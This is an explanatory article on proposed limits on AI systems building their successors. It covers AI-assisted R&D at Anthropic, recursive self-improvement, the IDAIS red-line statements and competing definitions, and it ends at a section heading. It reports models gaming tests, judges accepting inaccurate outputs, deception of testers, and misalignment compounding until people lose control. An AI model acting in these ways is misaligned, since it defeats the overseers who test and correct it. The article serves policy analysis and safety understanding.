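# Limits on AI systems training their own successors

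## How AI systems came to help build their successors

Limits on AI systems training their own successors are proposed rules that would forbid an AI system from building or substantially improving a new AI model, or would allow it only with human approval. A successor is a new model, or a much improved version of an existing one, that an earlier AI system helped to build. Such rules had nothing to restrict until around 2025, when AI systems began to write and run code on their own; before then, people did all the building. By late 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, were using those models for much of the work on the next ones.

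Much of the public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, draws on internal records of how staff use its Claude models. Anthropic was measuring itself, often with Claude as the judge. It published the piece days after filing confidentially to go public, as Scientific American noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The figures are still useful because most of them come from specific tests whose flaws the company described.

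### The steps from research question to release

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training means adjusting them until the model performs well. A training run is one continuous computation that does this, and much work comes before and after it.

AI research begins with choosing what to find out, such as which design to try or which weakness to fix. In 2023 people made these choices alone. They still make most of them, and Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, but models have begun to compete with people on smaller decisions. Anthropic's staff went through research sessions from early 2026 and picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. They showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher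 had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model of November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. These moments were selected because the researcher had chosen poorly. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models were judged better only about 20% of the time.

Next, developers gather and clean the data that the model will learn from. AI was helping with this by 2023, when Gunasekar and colleagues trained a small programming model partly on textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written, as described in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. As of late 2026, models also produce much of the data for the later stages of training, because they learn from their own graded attempts at problems.

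The change is clearest in the code that processes the data and runs the training. In 2023, an engineer might ask a chatbot for a few lines and paste them into a file. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. By May 2026, Claude's share was over 80%. That figure covers only code merged for production use. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

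The resulting speedup is harder to measure. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it doesn't account for code quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, had called the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report weak evidence, citing its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty people have in estimating their own speedup.

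Researchers test ideas on small models before they risk an expensive training run. In 2023 they designed, coded and monitored these experiments themselves. Anthropic now repeats one such exercise with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, and would presumably get further with more time. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply that a real training run would go 52 times faster. Comparing models on the same task is more reliable, and the gain by that measure was very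 large within a year.

A second experiment, also from April 2026, gave the agents (models that act on their own over many steps) more room. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Performance had a floor, the score of the weak supervisor alone, and a ceiling, the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. The measure was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

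share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. Claude agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times what two people work in an ordinary week. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for example, the researchers would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

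The next stage is the main training run, or pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In 2023 engineers started the run, watched it and repaired it when it failed. Agents now do some of the repairs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag, a job that would normally take two to three days. But according to Globaia's summary, METR judged in autumn 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

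Pretraining leaves a model that can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the next stage, reinforcement learning, as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. By 2023 AI already did some of the scoring. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), had a model judge answers for harmfulness against a written list of principles, a job human raters used to do. Since early 2025 developers have relied on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code that comes with tests, and the model learns from its own successful attempts. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits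 of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

In 2023, developers evaluated models mainly with fixed sets of questions and with people who compared answers. Claude now does much of the grading at Anthropic. It decides whether coding sessions succeeded and checks every proposed code change for bugs before the change can merge. Anthropic looked back at past failures of its chatbot website and found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Results graded this way are harder to trust, because a judge from the same family of models may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

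In 2023, company leaders decided whether to release a model, and they still do. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model too good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's staff kept using it, so a model can help build its successor without being released to the public.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The idea that such a process might reinforce itself is much older than the technology. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good (1965) reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent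 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he added, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. That forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on the date.

Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for a loop in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term, along with "seed AI" for the system that would start the loop. Whether the loop explodes depends on how much each round speeds up the next. Suppose the first successor takes twelve months and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never passes 24 months, however many rounds there are. If every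 round takes twelve months, progress is steady. If improvements get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them, the rounds get longer and progress gradually stops.

Companies disagree on what counts as AI improving itself. Some include any use of AI that feeds back into improving models, while others include only AI that improves models fully autonomously, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By the looser definition, it began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

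Distinguishing three stages clears up much of the confusion. In the first, AI speeds up human researchers, who decide what to do and do most of the work themselves. In the second, a person gives AI a subtask, such as finding out why training jobs crash, and gets back finished work some hours later. In the third, AI runs the whole process, from choosing the questions to producing the finished successor, while people at most observe. Good's argument concerns only the third stage.

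Anthropic has tried to measure how far along this path it is. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal chat and other documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the levels. By this estimate, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. It was at least a collaborator in over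 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

If Claude's ratings of itself are accurate, Anthropic's work lies mostly between the first and second stages, with a growing part well into the second. The level is debatable, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to attribute to bias, because the same kind of bias would presumably have affected both numbers.

Other developers are also moving toward automated AI research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the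 chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

### Why some people want a limit

The particular worry about AI systems building their successors is that they may pass on their own faults. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and present methods do it imperfectly. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to satisfy the letter of a test but miss its purpose. If that model writes the training problems, scoring programs and code for its successor, the tendency can affect all of them. The successor may have the tendency more strongly, and it may be harder to see, because the model that checks the successor has the same fault. Anthropic describes a future in which rare misalignment compounds from model to model, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Kaplan, the company's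 chief science officer, concludes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

Nobody has shown such compounding across several generations of frontier models, and alignment might instead improve. Models good enough at research could find solutions to alignment that people have missed, a possibility that Anthropic also raises. OpenAI says that self-improvement can help to align models, but that this does not make rapid self-improvement something to pursue. The case for a limit is that it is hard to tell early on whether alignment is getting better or worse, and if a mistake is found only after several generations, it may be too late to correct it.

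AI systems work much faster than people, so research speeds up as they do more of it, says Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. He calls the attempt to have AI systems build their successors "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". People need weeks or months of testing to understand a new model. If each successor arrives before they finish testing its predecessor, they will always be studying a model that has already been replaced. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores cannot settle whether this is happening, and that doing so requires measuring whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work. Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic, where monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week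 for a closer look and about 50 of them go to a person.

The final concern is concentration of power. A developer can use its best model to build the next one months before outsiders see either model, so a small lead may widen by itself. The developer would also need fewer employees, which leaves fewer people who could notice that something is wrong and refuse to go along. Anthropic imagines 100-person companies doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, and mentions surveillance of whole populations among the harmful uses. It says it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too, but concedes that outsiders currently cannot see what goes on inside AI companies.

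### Reasons for doubt

Some critics doubt the premise. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, considers AI that writes more of the code helpful technology but no "great leap", and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has written of a "hype train". Anthropic's share sale is a reason for suspicion, but it does not account for the results of the speedup test or the supervision experiment. The more serious doubts concern what still separates such results from a closed loop.

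One obstacle is compute. AI can generate ideas with little effort, but testing them takes chips and electricity, and a training run takes time however clever the system that designed it. In the example of the halving intervals, if every run occupies the available chips for two months, the intervals stop shrinking at two months and progress becomes fast but steady instead of explosive. Anthropic partly agrees. It expects that under full self-improvement, the pace would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to train. The disagreement is over the second factor. Claude made training code run faster in the speedup test, and a developer that needs half the computation per run has in effect doubled its chips.

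Weak research judgement is the obstacle with the most evidence. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers took questions from unpublished human papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents built the experimental setups competently but failed at nearly everything else. They used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This fits Epoch AI's findings on whether AI progress is accelerating. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, an unusual set of machine-learning puzzles that allowed only five attempts, showed none. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2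 Astra at real work?* reported a trial of six models, including the two strongest, on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Anthropic answers that AI seldom advances by flashes of insight. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are good at that. This is a stronger reply to the claim that AI cannot speed up progress without good judgement than to the claim that AI cannot yet run the whole loop, because the ordinary work also includes knowing when to abandon a failing approach, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at that.

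Even without any of these obstacles, speeding up one part of a job helps only so far. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI can speed up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, with 80 spent on code and experiments and 20 on choosing questions and judging results. If AI does the 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, an overall gain of about 3.6-fold. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the project still takes 20.8 days, and even infinitely fast AI could only cut it to 20, a fivefold gain. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models improve only about twice as fast. A similar limit may explain the difference,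 though the eightfold figure is itself inflated.

The law limits the speedup only while the human part stays the same size. If AI that works ten times faster on the code and experiments also does half of the choosing and judging in almost no time, the project drops from 28 days to 18, a bigger saving than the hundredfold speedup brought. The modest results on research judgement therefore matter more to the forecast than the much stronger results on code. For the same reason, a rule requiring human approval would limit speed. If each approval takes ten days, no successor can follow its parent in fewer than ten days, however fast the research becomes.

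## What scientists' statements say about self-improvement, 2017 to 2025

The clearest source for the idea that an AI system should need human approval before it builds a successor is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. About two dozen scientists, executives and policy experts signed it in Beijing. Researchers had made a milder request in 2017. Most statements since the Beijing one leave out self-improvement or mention it only as one way people might lose control of AI. None of these statements is binding, but later campaigns borrow wording from earlier ones, and a changed phrase can determine whether a rule would apply to what AI companies now do.

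### From strict control to a prohibition

The 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a meeting of AI researchers in California that January. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, if this could quickly make them much better or more numerous. About 5,700 people have signed the principles, including at least 1,200 AI or robotics researchers.

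Principle 22 assumes that someone may build such systems and calls only for care. It does not specify whether developers or governments should impose the measures, or define which measures would count as strict. It also covers only systems designed for self-improvement. Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose model, so on a literal reading the principle might not cover its large part in building the next Claude.

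Red lines first appeared in these texts in October 2023, at the opening dialogue, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, convened it with two colleagues. The joint statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has 19 signatories. They recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" and its copies. They did not specify what the lines should be or mention self-improvement.

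The participants drew the five lines at the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. They cover self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. Bengio and Yao signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them. Zhang Peng, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, but no employee of a leading American developer did.

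The self-improvement line of the Beijing statement requires "explicit human approval and assistance" before any AI system is to "be able to copy or improve itself." The restriction extends to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities." This extension matters more than the rest of the clause for the training of successors, because it covers a new model that Claude helps to train. Without it, a developer could argue that nothing had improved itself, since the old Claude is unchanged.

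Suppose a developer has an agent that can design and train a new model overnight. Principle 22 allows the developer to start the run if it takes strict precautions, and anyone who objects has to show that the precautions were too weak. The Beijing line forbids the run until a person has approved it and agreed to help. A missing approval is much easier to prove than a lax precaution. But the Beijing signatories set no standard for the approval, so a manager could click "yes" without reading anything. Principle 22 is more demanding in this respect because it requires the precautions to be strict. It is also hard to tell how much human help the Beijing line requires when AI does most of the work.

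The words "be able to" allow two readings. On the weaker reading, a model may know how to train a successor as long as it cannot reach the chips, data or passwords it would need until a person lets it. On the stricter reading, nobody should build a model that knows how. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), is closer to the stricter reading, since it describes the scientists as in favour of "prohibiting the development" of systems that can autonomously improve. The wording of the clause fits the weaker reading better, because a person's approval can give a model access but cannot take away a skill. Developers could satisfy the weaker reading with ordinary security work, while the stricter one could already rule out models that run experiments and rewrite training code by themselves.

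### How the Beijing signatories wanted to enforce the lines

Under the "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement" in IDAIS's Beijing statement, each government would require developers to register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability, so that it would know which advanced systems exist within its borders and have some means of stopping their distribution. The burden of proof would fall on developers rather than regulators. A developer would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that its model would not cross a red line, for instance through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof.

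Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met a common standard, which would put pressure on reluctant countries. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and they repeated a request from the Ditchley Park meeting that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day they presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, responded enthusiastically.

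Trade pressure is better at restricting the sale of AI products than the use of AI to train successors. A market ban would not have stopped Anthropic's Mythos Preview from working on the next model, because Mythos Preview was unreleased. Registration of training runs is the part of the roadmap that would cover such work. The other red lines depend on the one against deception, because a model that can reliably mislead its testers could pass every test and still be able to cross any line.

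### Self-improvement drops out of later statements

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The dialogue's 33 signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has no self-improvement clause of its own. It includes the Beijing clause only by reference, in saying that developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing.

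The Venice statement added a procedure in which states would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe, and states "could require" that independent experts approve it "prior to further training or deployment." Any person might give the approval in the Beijing clause, whereas the Venice procedure would have independent experts judge evidence. Their approval would apply to further training of any kind, whether people or AI systems carried it out, but the signatories offered this requirement to states only as an option.

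By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, deception had become the main concern. The 32 signatories warned that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) pointed out that earlier dialogues had described such risks as largely in the future. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive was one of the signatories. The scientists asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Neither Concordia AI's account nor the summary that IDAIS published mentions self-improvement.

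At the World AI Conference, which opened in the same city the day after the dialogue ended, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Around the same time, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" and self-replication. A technical report applied the framework to 18 leading models.

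On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, two nonprofit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, also signed. The signatories urge governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They propose no specific red lines, and their closest reference to self-improvement is a warning that people will find it harder to exert "meaningful human control".

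The organisers go further in their answers to common questions on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website. One of their examples, none of which the campaign endorses, is a prohibition on AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", which they credit to Chinese and American scientists. The word "significantly" was not in the Beijing wording and would exempt small improvements. The example also omits the requirement of human assistance and the sentence about creating new systems. Without that sentence, one could again argue that an AI system training a separate model is not improving itself. The organisers also define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but a prohibition that human authorisation can lift does not fit that definition.

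The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hinton and Bengio were among the early signatories, and the number of signatories later passed 106,000.

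This prohibition would apply to superintelligence however it is built, whereas the Beijing clause restricts a method of development. Developers could let AI systems train one successor after another as long as none was superintelligent, but they would violate the prohibition if they built a superintelligence with no help from AI. If Good was right that self-improvement ends in an intelligence explosion, the chain of successors would eventually include a prohibited system, but the statement doesn't specify at which successor developers would have to stop. The prohibition is also much harder to lift, because scientists and the public would both have to support lifting it, while the Beijing wording allows a training run with one person's approval and help.

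The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only as one of the challenges still ahead, and does not mention self-improvement. The omission is awkward because in the two years after the Beijing meeting, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

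| Statement | Act covered | What lifts the restriction | Who must act | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar Principle 22, 2017 | Systems designed for recursive self-improvement or self-copying | Nothing to lift: allowed under strict measures | Nobody named | None |
| CHAI, Ditchley Park, 2023 | Red lines without content | No exception | Governments and developers | Shutdown of the system and all its copies |
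| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Copying or improving itself, including the creation of equal or better systems | Explicit human approval and assistance | Governments; developers carry the burden of proof | Registration, international audit, access to markets |
| IDAIS, Venice, 2024 | The Beijing lines, by reference | Above a threshold, possibly expert approval of a safety case | States and developers | Independent audits, incentives and penalties |
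| IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025 | Behaviour that AI must never show, with a focus on deception | No exception | Developers and the international community | International body for standards and verification |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | Governments | "Robust", without details |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | None |

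### The deadline at the end of 2026

The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' plan, published on its website, would at most have started treaty negotiations by then. States might endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July might produce a fuller list. By December, either supporters would introduce a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries would open them.

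In early December 2026, governments have no such agreement. The closest they have come was on 22 September, a year to the day after the launch, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Germany, Canada and Australia signed. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not, so the call lacked the governments with direct authority over most frontier developers. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that meetings that summer had already shown a growing split between the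 two largest AI powers.

At the end of September, after a meeting at the White House, AI company executives signed what they called a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet that deadline, the framework will come almost a year after the date set in the Global Call.

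The campaign's organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, and report that the participating experts repeatedly identified the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Self-improvement is not a separate item here either. If a treaty were based on this list, a limit on AI systems training their successors would have to fall under loss of control, and negotiators would have to decide what it covers.

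### What a statement achieves without a definition or an enforcer

Within days of the Beijing meeting, DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) questioned whether the list was realistic and how soon coding tools would cross the self-improvement line. The question has become harder to answer. Engineers were already using AI to write small pieces of training code in 2024, and the Beijing clause doesn't specify how much improvement counts or how much human help is enough to stay within the line. Without misreading the text, one person could conclude that the line was crossed in 2024 and another could deny in 2026 that it had been crossed at all.

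Dong Ting of Tsinghua University objects on different grounds. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong blames the failures of international cooperation partly on the mixing of technical and geopolitical arguments. If a government uses talk of risk to shut out a foreign competitor, others cannot easily tell whether it is worried about safety or market share. This is a particular problem for the Beijing roadmap, under which an audit would decide who may sell AI abroad. Chinese companies would have reason to distrust an audit built around American companies' closed models.

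Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he contrasts preventing risks, which he labels passive, with actively improving how people and AI live together. He also asks what should happen with AI that can evolve by itself.

A statement can be precise and still be ineffective. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading lab paused.

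The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say scientists and diplomats have to define the lines together, so the campaign does not define them itself. They expect enforcement to combine a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They cite the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on such things. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

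Some of these precedents are more helpful than others. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Inspectors can count chemical stockpiles, but an AI system's work on its successor looks much like ordinary engineering, so they would have to find out what a computation was for. The organisers also mention the Mine Ban Treaty, which other countries concluded without the largest military powers. A similar treaty could commit its members and build a norm, but it would not bind American or Chinese developers unless their governments joined.

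A better defence of the statements is that they work indirectly. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, drawing partly on research into informal diplomacy. Heide now runs the organisation behind IDAIS, so he has a stake in this view, but it has some outside support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's national AI safety association partly to years of contact between Chinese scientists and international forums. The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be another case. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and ten months later the laboratory had set its own red line for autonomous AI research and reported the results of testing models for signs of crossing it. It didn't need a treaty to do that, but without a treaty, a developer whose model failed the test would be free to continue.

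## What counts as an AI system training its successor

A rule that restricts AI systems from training their successors has to define what counts as doing so, because AI now contributes to almost every step of building a model. Existing definitions differ widely. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as "when AI systems help train their successors". That includes ordinary work at Anthropic, so a ban based on his definition would stop much of today's AI development. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention. Nobody has achieved this, so a ban based on that definition would not stop any current development.

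An imaginary developer makes the differences easier to see. Its current model is called Alder, and it is building a successor called Birch. Alder contributes in five ways:

- A researcher uses Alder as a coding assistant to write a program that removes duplicate pages from Birch's training data.
- An agent running on Alder rewrites Birch's training code so that it needs a fifth less computation.
- Another agent spends the night on forty small fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning is extra training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples, and the agent picks the examples.
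- Alder grades Birch's answers during reinforcement learning, and Birch's weights change according to the grades.
- An agent starts Birch's main training run. People designed the run, but the agent decides when it is ready, and nobody confirms the decision.

### Six ways to describe the act

The narrowest candidate definition covers only models that change their own weights. Such a model resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2007, a theoretical design described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). The Gödel machine could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Models have now changed their own weights in a few experiments. *递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller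 models gained nothing or damaged themselves.

This definition covers none of the five workflows, because Alder's weights never change. It also leaves out the software around a model, which manages its tools and prompts it to retry. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that worked on such software for 17 hours, at a computing cost of about $50. With the revised software and the same weights, the model Kimi K3 solved 79 of 89 test tasks, up from 69.

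Starting a training run is easier to check because it leaves a record of who or what gave the command and which chips were used. A definition based on it would cover Birch's main run, the overnight experiments, and the agent that speeds up the training code, since that agent has to run the code to measure its speed. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them. The definition would therefore affect a lot of routine research, yet a developer could avoid it by having an engineer start a run that Alder had designed entirely.

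A rule about who chooses a model's design would close that gap, and it is closer to what most people have in mind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI system "designing and creating another, better AI system". But Birch could have the same design as Alder and learn from more data on more chips, so there would be no new design to choose. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called AI4AI-Bench, most agents still don't make design changes as deep as altering the core learning algorithm. Choices are also hard to attribute. If Alder proposes three designs and an engineer picks one in five minutes, either could count as the designer.

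Anthropic has avoided the question of who decides by restricting topics. Willison (2026) quotes the documentation for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. It describes safeguards that make Claude less effective on requests aimed at frontier language models, such as "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design". A topic is easy to recognise in a request, but restricting it affects a researcher who wants help with a few lines of code as much as an agent working alone.

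Producing training data or reward signals (the scores a model learns from) could also count as training a successor. This includes Alder's grading of Birch, which may shape Birch's behaviour more than any other contribution on the list. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, stayed the same. A successor trained on such grades would learn to produce outputs that the judge accepts, even if they are inaccurate.

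A strict rule on AI-made data would be difficult to apply because any large collection of recent web pages contains text that AI systems wrote. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts to design practice tasks for models, including simulated offices and marking schemes, and argues that agents are now improving every part of this process. Developers would have to separate human contributions from AI ones in millions of examples, and the rule would still not cover the faster training code.

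The Beijing statement's phrase about new systems "of similar or greater abilities" defines the act by its result. That has two advantages. It doesn't matter whether Alder wrote the code, chose the data or started the run, and the forty small experiments fall outside the rule because none of them produces anything near Alder's level. But nobody knows Birch's abilities until the run is well under way, so a rule that requires approval beforehand would have to rely on a forecast of them. "Similar" is also vague. Birch might be much better than Alder at programming and slightly worse at medicine. A smaller, cheaper version of Alder with 95% of its abilities would presumably count as similar, even though it would be no advance on Alder.

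The last candidate is copying. A copy is the least like a successor, since it is no better than the original and requires no training. Copying still matters, because a thousand copies of Alder can do more research than one. Developers start new copies of their models all day to serve customers, so a ban on copying has to specify who may start a copy and with whose permission.

### How the Fudan study declared a red line crossed

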